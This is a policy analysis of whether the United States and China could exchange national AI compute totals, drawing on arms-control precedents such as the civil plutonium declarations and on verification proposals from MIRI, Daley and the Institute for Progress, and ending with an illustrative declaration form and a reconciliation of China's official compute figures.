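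The Warsaw Pact published its figures in January 1989. A senior European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (*East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*) that the figures would probably not be crucial to the next negotiations, because NATO now cared more about agreeing on limits and ways to verify them than about a common starting count. The MBFR talks ended without an agreement that February. The talks that replaced them produced a treaty in 1990 that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, supported by inspections, without requiring agreement on past force levels.

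An exchange of compute totals would not require either side to give up chips, so the starting figure would matter less than it did in Vienna. If the governments later used that figure to set a cap, they would probably face the same dispute.

### Plutonium: the closest match

The scheme most like an aggregate declaration covers civil plutonium. Plutonium separated from used reactor fuel can go into new fuel or into bombs. In 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to publish their civil stocks every year. A British minister told Parliament that the aim was better transparency and public confidence (Hansard, 1997), which is a more modest goal than preventing a rival from misjudging a military threat.

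The guidelines appear in IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), also known by its document number, INFCIRC/549. They include a one-page form for the stock on 31 December:

- Each state reports national totals for plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in manufacture, in finished fuel and elsewhere.
- It rounds each figure to the nearest 100 kg and can report smaller amounts simply as less than 50 kg.
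- Separate lines show material that belongs to foreigners, material the state holds abroad and material in transit.

Each state has to keep accurate accounts and check its own records. The guidelines authorise the IAEA to circulate the published totals but not to check them. Separate agreements place some of the plutonium under inspection. *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, puts the inspected amount at 146 of the 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024.

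| State | Plutonium it owns or last declared | Recent reporting |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 tonnes | Reported for 2024 |
| France | 99.25 tonnes | Reported for 2024 |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | Reported for 2024 |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes | Skipped 2023, reported for 2024 |
| Japan | 44.4 tonnes | Reported for 2024 |
| China | 40.9 kg, at the end of 2016 | Nothing for 2017–2024, as of March 2026 |

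Belgium, Germany and Switzerland also reported for 2024, but have little or no separated plutonium at home.

Reporting was incomplete from the start. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found that by late 1999 Russia and China had not declared their plutonium stocks for the end of 1997. Belgium, Germany and Switzerland left out foreign-owned plutonium and their own plutonium held abroad.

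China is the only participant that has stopped reporting altogether. It had promised less than the others, because it did not commit to an annual estimate of the plutonium in its used fuel. It declared 13.8 kg of plutonium for the end of 2010, according to IPFM's *Countries*, and 40.9 kg in its last report, IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The IAEA takes 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so 40.9 kg is enough for about five. The declared plutonium was always a small part of China's stock, which also includes an estimated 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that the guidelines do not cover.

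Outsiders have drawn conclusions from the silence. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, mentions it in an assessment of whether China's plutonium supply will limit its nuclear build-up. But a missing report is ambiguous evidence. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recorded that Britain had not submitted its 2023 declaration as of March 2025. Britain had submitted it in September 2024, but the IAEA did not put it online until June 2025, according to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025). If governments exchanged compute totals, they would need to confirm that a report was late before drawing conclusions from its absence.

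States can also keep reporting but disclose less. Japan publishes its plutonium accounts, which used to list each facility and process. Matsukubo explains in *Reference Material* that the government began merging these figures at the end of 2022, so readers can no longer follow the material as closely.

Despite these gaps, the scheme has lasted nearly 30 years without inspections of its own, and the other eight states continued after China stopped. New START's exchange ended when one of its two members left. A compute exchange that included other countries with many chips might therefore be more likely to survive a withdrawal than one between only the United States and China, although it would be of limited use without China.

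The declarations have also left independent analysts with less to estimate. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world has about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The states in the scheme have declared roughly two-thirds of it, and most of the rest is in weapons or available for them. Military stocks can stay secret in this scheme because governments keep them apart from civil ones. The UK government once went further and published its total stocks outside international safeguards, including 7.6 tonnes of plutonium.

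Because the form lists foreign-owned material separately, states can partly check each other's figures without inspectors. Japan reported about 14.1 tonnes of plutonium in France at the end of 2024, and France reported holding 14.45 tonnes for foreign owners, enough to cover Japan's. If France had reported only 10 tonnes, at least one of the two figures would have been wrong. Host countries and foreign customers could report rented chips in the same way, but the check works only if both sides report and neither helps the other lie.

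### Iraq: correct declarations, missing facilities

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors regularly compared its accounts with what they found at declared facilities, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. Baker concludes that Iraq came close to building a bomb and that outsiders discovered the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

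The inspectors' methods worked as intended. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Inspections that counted chips only at declared data centers might likewise encourage a state to keep its hidden reserve elsewhere.

Baker lists several explanations for why negotiators had left this gap. They assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them, and that most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry alone. They also thought governments would reject inspections of undeclared places, and they knew of no good way for the IAEA to find them itself. Two governments that exchanged compute totals without inspectors would again be assuming that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities.

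After 1991 the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as taking samples to look for traces of nuclear material. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave it wider inspection powers in states that accept the protocol on top of their safeguards agreements. In 2021, 132 states had both agreements, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities. Its inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

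### South Africa: checking a stock against past production

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991 and declaring its remaining nuclear material. Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium they were shown, but they also had to judge whether the country had produced more. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons programme until 1993.

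Inspectors therefore reconstructed what the country's enrichment plant could have made. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and separates it into a small amount of product, rich in uranium-235, and a large amount of waste, called tails. Because the uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, the product can be calculated as:

product = feed × (feed % − tails %) ÷ (product % − tails %)

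Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into product that was 90% uranium-235. If its tails contained 0.30% uranium-235, it would have made about 458 kg. If they contained 0.35%, it would have made about 403 kg. The 55 kg difference is enough for two bombs by the IAEA's standard of 25 kg of uranium-235 each.

Inspectors needed years of detailed operating records to narrow such uncertainties, and South Africa gave them access. They concluded that its declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Baker notes that the IAEA also learned from the experience what it would need in order to show that a country had no undeclared facilities.

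The same approach could reveal a false declaration. When North Korea accepted safeguards, the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. The discovery warned other governments and led to years of diplomacy, but it gave them no way to stop the programme, and North Korea eventually built nuclear weapons.

A chip factory's records could support a similar reconstruction. The factory's output depends on how many silicon wafers it processes, how many chips fit on each wafer and what share of those chips work. An error in that share would distort the estimate much as an error in the tails does. The South African case is unusually favourable, because the government had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it. A state that still valued its compute would have less reason to share its factories' records.

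### When a total was enough

Exchanging totals without inspection worked best when each side could already count the other's forces. SALT II's numbers were credible because satellites could observe the silos, and Soviet defense minister Dmitry Yazov wanted accurate troop figures because he thought Western intelligence would catch a false one. At the Vienna talks on troop reductions, NATO's estimate and the Warsaw Pact's declaration differed by almost 200,000 people, and exchanging the figures again did not resolve the dispute.

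This creates a difficulty for compute reporting, which would be most useful where intelligence is weakest. If American analysts knew China's compute stock to within 5%, they could easily check a declaration but would learn little from it. If their estimate could be wrong by half, an honest declaration would be much more useful, but they could not tell whether it was honest. Reported totals are therefore most likely to help between these extremes, where a rival can estimate the stock well enough to detect a large lie but not well enough to guide policy. They could also help to show where the two sides' definitions differ.

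The plutonium scheme has worked without full inspection partly because little depended on it. No state had to reduce its stock because of the figures it reported, and the most sensitive material was excluded. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors were looking for amounts small enough to hide, and a mistake could have let Iraq acquire nuclear weapons. A compute exchange intended only to improve public estimates might work with unchecked totals, but a government deciding whether to attack would need much better evidence.

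Baker argues that weak verification systems can be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, and all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly when they have the political will.

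This does not happen automatically. The plutonium guidelines still provide no check on the published totals, and one of their nine members has left. The IAEA's powers grew after Iraq, but each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and many still have not. If governments begin with compute totals and want more later, they would do well to agree at the start when to review the system and what they might add.

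### How chips differ from missiles and plutonium

Reporting AI chips is more complicated than reporting missiles, which governments own, because private companies own most of the chips. But there is a precedent in nuclear power, where governments require companies that run plants to keep accounts of nuclear material for the IAEA. Baker found that states worried about inspectors stealing commercial secrets and about foreign competitors avoiding the same burden. The nuclear-armed states eased the second concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States and China might similarly have to offer each other equal treatment.

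There are also far more chips to count than there were weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each declared fewer than 3,000 launchers and bombers under SALT II, while the five largest American cloud companies alone own the equivalent of more than 10 million H100s. An inspector could check every missile in a sample of bases by eye. A national chip total would have to come mostly from company records, and inspectors could check only a small share of the chips.

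Chips are easier to move and hide than missiles. A silo cannot move, and even mobile missiles need large vehicles and special bases, while smuggled chips travel in ordinary freight. Small amounts of plutonium are also easy to transport, but plutonium emits radiation and can leave traces for inspectors to find, whereas a chip removed from a building leaves no comparable trace.

AI compute differs most from the weapons and plutonium counted in earlier exchanges in how fast it grows. The Soviet total in SALT II did not change between November 1978 and June 1979, and the world's declared civil plutonium grew by about 1% in 2024, while global AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The IAEA published China's last plutonium declaration nearly ten months after the date it described. If a country's compute grew at the global rate, its stock would be about 2.6 times the declared figure after the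 same delay. Even an honest compute total would need to appear within weeks of the date it describes, and probably every quarter, to be of much use.

Rapid growth in chip stocks also makes old hidden reserves less important, whereas hidden plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades. If a country hid chips equal to 20% of its declared stock, and the declared stock grew at the global rate while the reserve did not, the reserve would equal only about 2% of the declared stock two years later. An early declaration could therefore omit a good deal without misleading a rival for long, provided the rival could reliably track new chips.

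## Proposals for reporting compute between states

Few writers, if any, propose that states exchange only national compute totals. Most ask for more because they want to limit what states do with their chips, or at least get early warning of it, and a total provides neither limits nor warning. Several of their proposals would still produce a national total as a by-product.

The general case for tracking compute draws heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). The paper argues that governments can use compute to see what AI developers are doing, and observes that states take a close interest in how much compute other states have. But collecting figures from its own companies does not commit a government to sharing them with a rival.

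### National totals

The proposal closest to an exchange of totals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. An appendix to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, outlines how the United States and China might build up to a full agreement. In the first stage, both would track AI chips at home and abroad and make "limited declarations" of what they found. In the next, they would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers involved.

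MIRI calls this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and gives no format or timetable for the first declarations. A national total would suit those declarations because it reveals less than the yearly disclosures that follow.

American politicians have also proposed a policy based on China's national compute total, but it would not require China to report that total. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed holding China's aggregate computing power to 10% of America's. US intelligence agencies would estimate China's total every year, and the department would adjust its chip export limits to match.

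Current estimates are too rough to show whether China's stock of compute is below a limit of 10% of what the five largest American cloud companies own. On Epoch AI's figures, that limit would be about 1.4 million H100e. China's stock is below it if smuggled chips are left out and above it if they are included. A Chinese declaration could settle the matter, but Beijing would know that a higher figure might reduce what it is allowed to import.

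### Lists of sites

MIRI's full treaty would require each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e with a joint technical body within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

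A government with such a register could add up the entries to produce a national total that omits only very small clusters. Its rival could not identify the sites from the total.

MIRI doubts that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. Its draft treaty therefore lets foreign inspectors observe while each state gathers its chips into declared facilities. The same doubt applies to reported totals that no one verifies, but it is a bigger problem for MIRI's treaty, which has to prevent even one secret project, than for an exchange meant only to correct large errors.

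The United States already seeks some information about foreign data centers through its export rules, and Chinese scholars have objected. An analysis from Fudan University examines a rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need prior US approval. Applicants would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including the data center's purpose. The analysis describes this as largely one-way transparency. An exchange between governments would address that objection only if the United States reported its own compute on the same terms.

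### Declared training runs

Daley's reference case, published in August 2026, is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the two governments, would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to a site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

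The aim is to give each state warning, so timing matters more than in an exchange of totals. Daley points out that a government gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Daley chose this case to examine the problems of verification, not as a finished plan. A working system would need help from other countries that host chips, and both governments would have to want it. He thinks they might if each expected the race to continue, doubted that a small lead would last, and feared the cost of an emergency effort to catch up more than it valued secrecy. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

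That condition is easier to meet when states report national totals. A leading state can reveal how many chips it has without revealing when it will use them for a decisive training run, but its rival therefore gets much less warning.

### Caps with monitoring

MIRI's draft goes furthest. It sets limits on the computation used in a single training run:

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** developers need not report the run.
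- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** the state reports the run before it starts and gives the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** the treaty bans the run.

The ban on further training of models that existed before the treaty would begin at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the treaty, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

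The 16-chip registration threshold follows from these limits. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours.

A hidden reserve matters less if a government only wants to know roughly how strong its rival is, because an old reserve soon becomes a small share of a fast-growing national total. Such a government can tolerate omissions that would make a cap ineffective. MIRI argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This is right under its cap, because 10,000 old chips could be used to break the ban just as quickly however many other chips the country had.

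An agreement can subject one country to more monitoring than another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and is close to a decisive breakthrough. China threatens war, and the two countries agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring falls on the United States because most of the chips are there. In return, the United States avoids a war. It might also share older models or some of the economic gains with China. The scenario shows why the country with more compute may have more to lose from detailed reporting.

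| Level | Proposal | What states report | To whom | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total | MIRI, first stage | "Limited declarations" of data on chips and AI research | Not specified | Not specified | Build confidence |
| List of sites | MIRI, second stage | Data center locations and capacities for major AI systems | The other government, in confidence | Yearly | Avoid misreading rapid progress |
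| List of sites | MIRI, full treaty | Every cluster above 16 H100e | Joint technical body | At least every 90 days | Support a cap |
| Large training runs | Daley | Runs above an agreed size | Joint secretariat | Before each run | Give warning |
| Cap with monitoring | MIRI, full treaty | Runs above 10^22 FLOP, with code and data | Technical body and inspectors | Before each run | Prevent superintelligence |

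### The July letter and the Institute for Progress

Interest in agreements of this kind grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI was close to doing AI research by itself and asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define pacing or ask for an exchange of compute data. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

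The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to turn the letter into policy. It proposes that governments identify in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. If a developer began one of those kinds of research, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Developers could still improve their models quickly, so this would restrain them much less than MIRI's cap.

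It is also harder to check. Counting chips would not show whether they were running safety research or designing a more capable model. IFP thinks that without better verification tools, governments might have to shut data centers down entirely, and "pacing" would in practice mean pausing. It therefore recommends that the United States:

- set up a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to develop tools that show how chips are being used;
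- hold competitions in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats;
- build a pilot data center whose workloads outsiders can verify;
- direct intelligence agencies to find rivals' large data centers and learn what they are used for;
- keep a registry of who buys American AI chips.

IFP's 23 recommendations do not include an exchange of national totals, but two of them would make such an exchange more useful. The chip registry would help Washington calculate its own total, and better intelligence would help it judge China's.

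IFP recommends using the talks with China to work on common guidelines for managing automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side might accept. It also wants the United States to tighten export controls to widen its lead in compute over China from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold. IFP expects a larger lead to give the United States leverage, but it could equally make China less willing to disclose how far behind it is.

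### Domestic rules that could supply the figures

A government can report only the compute it knows about, and neither the United States nor China has a published total that the other could use as it stands.

The United States came closest to collecting the data under President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold is equal to about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 in 16-bit. Even full compliance would not have produced a national total, because a company with a million H100s in 50 separate clusters of 20,000 would not have had to report any of them.

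According to IFP, the US government began gathering information privately in January 2024, using its powers under the Defense Production Act. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting in January 2025. His administration has created a framework for controlling the release of leading models, but the Center for American Progress reports that its terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers are asked about their compute.

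European Union law requires reporting on both models and data centers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the European Commission if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Separate energy rules require operators to report each year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 500 kilowatts could power at most about 700 H100s. This threshold is far lower than the American one was, but operators report electricity and other energy data, not the number of AI chips. Data centers used solely for defence are exempt. The EU could use these reports to estimate an upper limit on its members' AI compute, but would need to ask operators about their chips to calculate the total.

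China's industry ministry publishes a total for the country's compute but does not state the arithmetic precision used to measure it, so the figure in H100 equivalents (H100e) is uncertain by a factor of two. China could remove that uncertainty by stating the precision, without revealing any sites. The United States would need new reporting powers or voluntary cooperation from its cloud companies to report a total.

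A rival government also has to decide whether to believe domestic reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. The problem is greater between rival governments, because the government that passes on the companies' figures has its own reasons to alter them.

### The US-China talks in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Their officials then prepared for a dialogue on AI in September.

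Before it began, Chinese state television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster called on the United States to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. Reporting a compute total involves both security and competition, because it can prevent a dangerous misjudgement but also shows a competitor how the race is going. Beijing could therefore use its own distinction to refuse to discuss compute totals.

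*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Xi's visit to Washington in late September ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Both governments then announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote AI, and neither quoted passage mentions compute data.

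Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, adds that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip export controls off the agenda, and that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as an incident. It connects the new channel with a CNN report about a near miss that spring, in which an AI chatbot wrongly told US military analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's claim. The connection is based only on the order of events, and neither government has confirmed it. An incident channel might help in such a case, but knowing China's compute stock would not.

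Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish basic guardrails for AI, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

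Nothing public suggests that compute data was on the agenda in May, September or November. Outside advisers have not pushed for it either. The Center for American Progress suggested five results for the September talks: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by the presidents. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, one to two years of work should produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

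The dialogue could still include compute totals later. Brookings favours regular sharing of information and advises against treating the talks as a negotiation in which each side gives something up. Governments could exchange totals under that approach, because neither would have to change how it uses its chips.

### Whether arms control is ready for AI

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that neither the diplomacy nor the verification tools of arms control are prepared for AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument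 can show in advance that an AI system will behave dangerously.

They add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They therefore think it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and see confidence-building measures as a more realistic step.

Their strongest point concerns how AI systems behave, which a compute total is not meant to measure. Inspectors can count chips, much as they counted missiles. The other two difficulties apply. Companies hold most of the data, and a negotiation as long as the Vienna talks on troops would be useless when the stock of compute more than triples each year.

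Expertise is also scarce. IFP reports that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Daley recommends that scientists, companies and government agencies begin testing methods together before their governments commit to positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before states agreed on a comprehensive ban. An AI group would need to work in much shorter cycles. It could start by having both countries count the same sample of chips and compare their answers, to reveal disagreements about the unit before either government declared anything.

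### A specimen declaration

The form below is an illustration with an invented state and figures. It borrows several features from the civil plutonium form, including rounded figures and separate lines for foreign-owned material and stocks abroad. The unit, the H100e, comes from MIRI's draft, which defines it by the chip's 16-bit speed. The form does not identify any company, site or use.

State A reports every quarter, rounding each quantity to the nearest 10,000 H100e. It also shows how the total has changed since the last report, so State B can compare the additions with what it knows about chip production and imports.

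| Illustration only | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declaring state and recipient | State A, to State B in confidence |
| Date of the count | 31 March 2027 |
| Date of delivery | 30 April 2027 |
| Unit | 1 H100e = 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic |
| A. Chips installed on national territory | 1,640,000 H100e |
| B. Chips in storage or transit on national territory | 210,000 H100e |
| **C. National total (A + B)** | **1,850,000 H100e** |
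| Part of C that foreigners own | 120,000 H100e |
| D. Chips that State A's nationals own abroad (not in C) | 90,000 H100e |
| E. Chips that State A's nationals rent abroad (not in C) | 700,000 H100e |
| F. National total on 31 December 2026 | 1,380,000 H100e |
| G. Chips made or imported since then | 490,000 H100e |
| H. Chips exported or retired since then | 20,000 H100e |
| Check | F + G − H = C |
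| Estimated error in C | 5% either way |
| Left out | Clusters of 16 H100e or fewer |
| Responsible official | Head of State A's statistics office |

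## What a national compute total would count and what it would show

On 21 April 2026, a Chinese vice-minister of industry, Zhang Yunming, announced that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflop/s by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). This figure and China's total on TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, describe different kinds of arithmetic on different sets of machines, and most of the gap between them disappears once they are compared properly. A South China Morning Post article, which The Star also ran as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, found the announced figure to be more than 6,000 times the TOP500 total and raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of unreported compute.

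### Units and coverage

Computers can store numbers in longer or shorter formats. Many scientific simulations need the precision of 64-bit numbers, but AI models can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on a 64-bit test called High Performance Linpack.

English-language reports of China's figure usually leave out the format. The industry ministry (MIIT) does give it in Chinese: its text, as quoted by China News Service (2026), labels the 1,882 exaflop/s "FP16", meaning 16-bit. An H100's peak speed in that format is 989 teraflop/s, so:

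1,882 exaflop/s ÷ 989 teraflop/s ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Xinhua (2026) gives the same label for the June figure of 2,185 exaflop/s, so that figure equals 2.2 million H100e. It would equal 1.1 million if it were measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

The Star puts the March figure at roughly 120 to 230 exaflop/s in TOP500's format. The Chinese machines on the list had a combined speed of about 0.3 exaflop/s (1,882 ÷ 6,000), so the gap shrinks from 6,000-fold to roughly 400- to 700-fold.

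The rest is mostly due to coverage, since TOP500 includes only machines whose operators submit a result, and most AI data centers are not on it. The list is also becoming a poorer guide to new hardware. The November 2026 edition had 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centers buying up new equipment.

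Estimates of AI chips are a better comparison. China's National Data Administration reported 1,590 exaflop/s for the end of 2025, also in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 1.6 million H100e. That falls between Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.1 million, which leaves out smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips but not rented ones. The official figure is therefore no evidence that China has thousands of times more compute than outsiders believed.

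### LineShine and the missing supercomputers

China has supercomputers that are missing from public lists. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that Chinese institutions were once keen to take part but stopped submitting their most advanced machines as tensions and US export controls grew.

China's own ranking was no more revealing. *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the list had no new systems and a combined speed of 1.406 exaflop/s, barely more than the year before. Dongarra had said that China had at least three machines of 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s and another of 2 exaflop/s. Nobody has confirmed this, but if he was right, each of these machines was about as fast as the whole list, or faster.

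In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, about seven times the combined speed of the Chinese machines in the April comparison. It was China's first new entry in three years, according to The Express Tribune (2026). LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a data center, but a satellite image would not have shown the machine's speed.

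LineShine matters much less for AI. It uses general-purpose processors, without separate chips for low-precision arithmetic. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune thought it said more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. TOP500 also publishes a mixed-precision test, in which machines can do much of the work in shorter formats:

| Machine | Country | 64-bit test | Mixed-precision test |
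|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 exaflop/s (1st) | 7.92 exaflop/s (4th) |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 exaflop/s (2nd) | 16.7 exaflop/s (1st) |

Which country has the fastest supercomputer depends on the number format used to measure speed. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives China's reported total for the end of September as 2,592 exaflop/s. Even at its mixed-precision speed, LineShine would add only about 0.3% to that. Nobody could tell from a national total with a 5% margin of error whether it included the world's top-ranked supercomputer.

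The November list had no other large new Chinese machine. It had 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

### Rules for counting

Two governments that wanted to exchange totals would first have to agree on which computers to count. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines compute as the sum of general-purpose, "intelligent" (AI) and supercomputing power. It equates one exaflop/s with about 500,000 ordinary server processors, but about 1,000 H100s reach the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

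The plan's target was more than 300 exaflop/s by 2025, with 35%, or about 105 exaflop/s, for AI. The official AI figure for the end of that year was 15 times that AI target. China certainly built quickly, but the plan does not specify a number format, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is growth.

Even within one country and one year, official totals can differ widely. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), from a research institute under the ministry, gives two for 2022:

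- **180 exaflop/s**, for data centers and other computing facilities;
- **302 exaflop/s**, based on all the servers shipped in the previous six years, plus supercomputers. This consists of 120 exaflop/s of general-purpose compute, 178.5 of AI compute and 3.9 of supercomputing.

CAICT converted the three kinds of compute to 32-bit arithmetic so it could add them together. Its total of 178.5 exaflop/s for 2022 is therefore not directly comparable with the 1,882 exaflop/s for March 2026, which is a 16-bit figure. Under the six-year rule, a six-year-old server counts in full and a seven-year-old one does not count at all, whether or not either is in use.

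CAICT used this method to estimate that China had 39% of the world's AI compute in 2022 and the United States had 31%. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10% of the compute added since then ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two estimates cover different periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a government that relied on CAICT's method in 2022 would have thought China was in the lead, and comparing that ranking with a later one based on different rules would be risky.

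CAICT leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan because it lacks comparable data. If the ministry leaves them out too, its total excludes the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Those chips would add nearly a quarter to the September figure.

A total in H100e overstates what a country can do with its domestic chips if they fall further short of their peak speed than an H100 does. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak on the Linpack test, but only 0.022 exaflop/s, less than 1% of its peak, on a test designed to resemble data-heavy scientific work. AI chips also fall short of their peak, by an amount that depends on the work and the software. This shortfall does not distort the total if every chip falls short by the same proportion as an H100.

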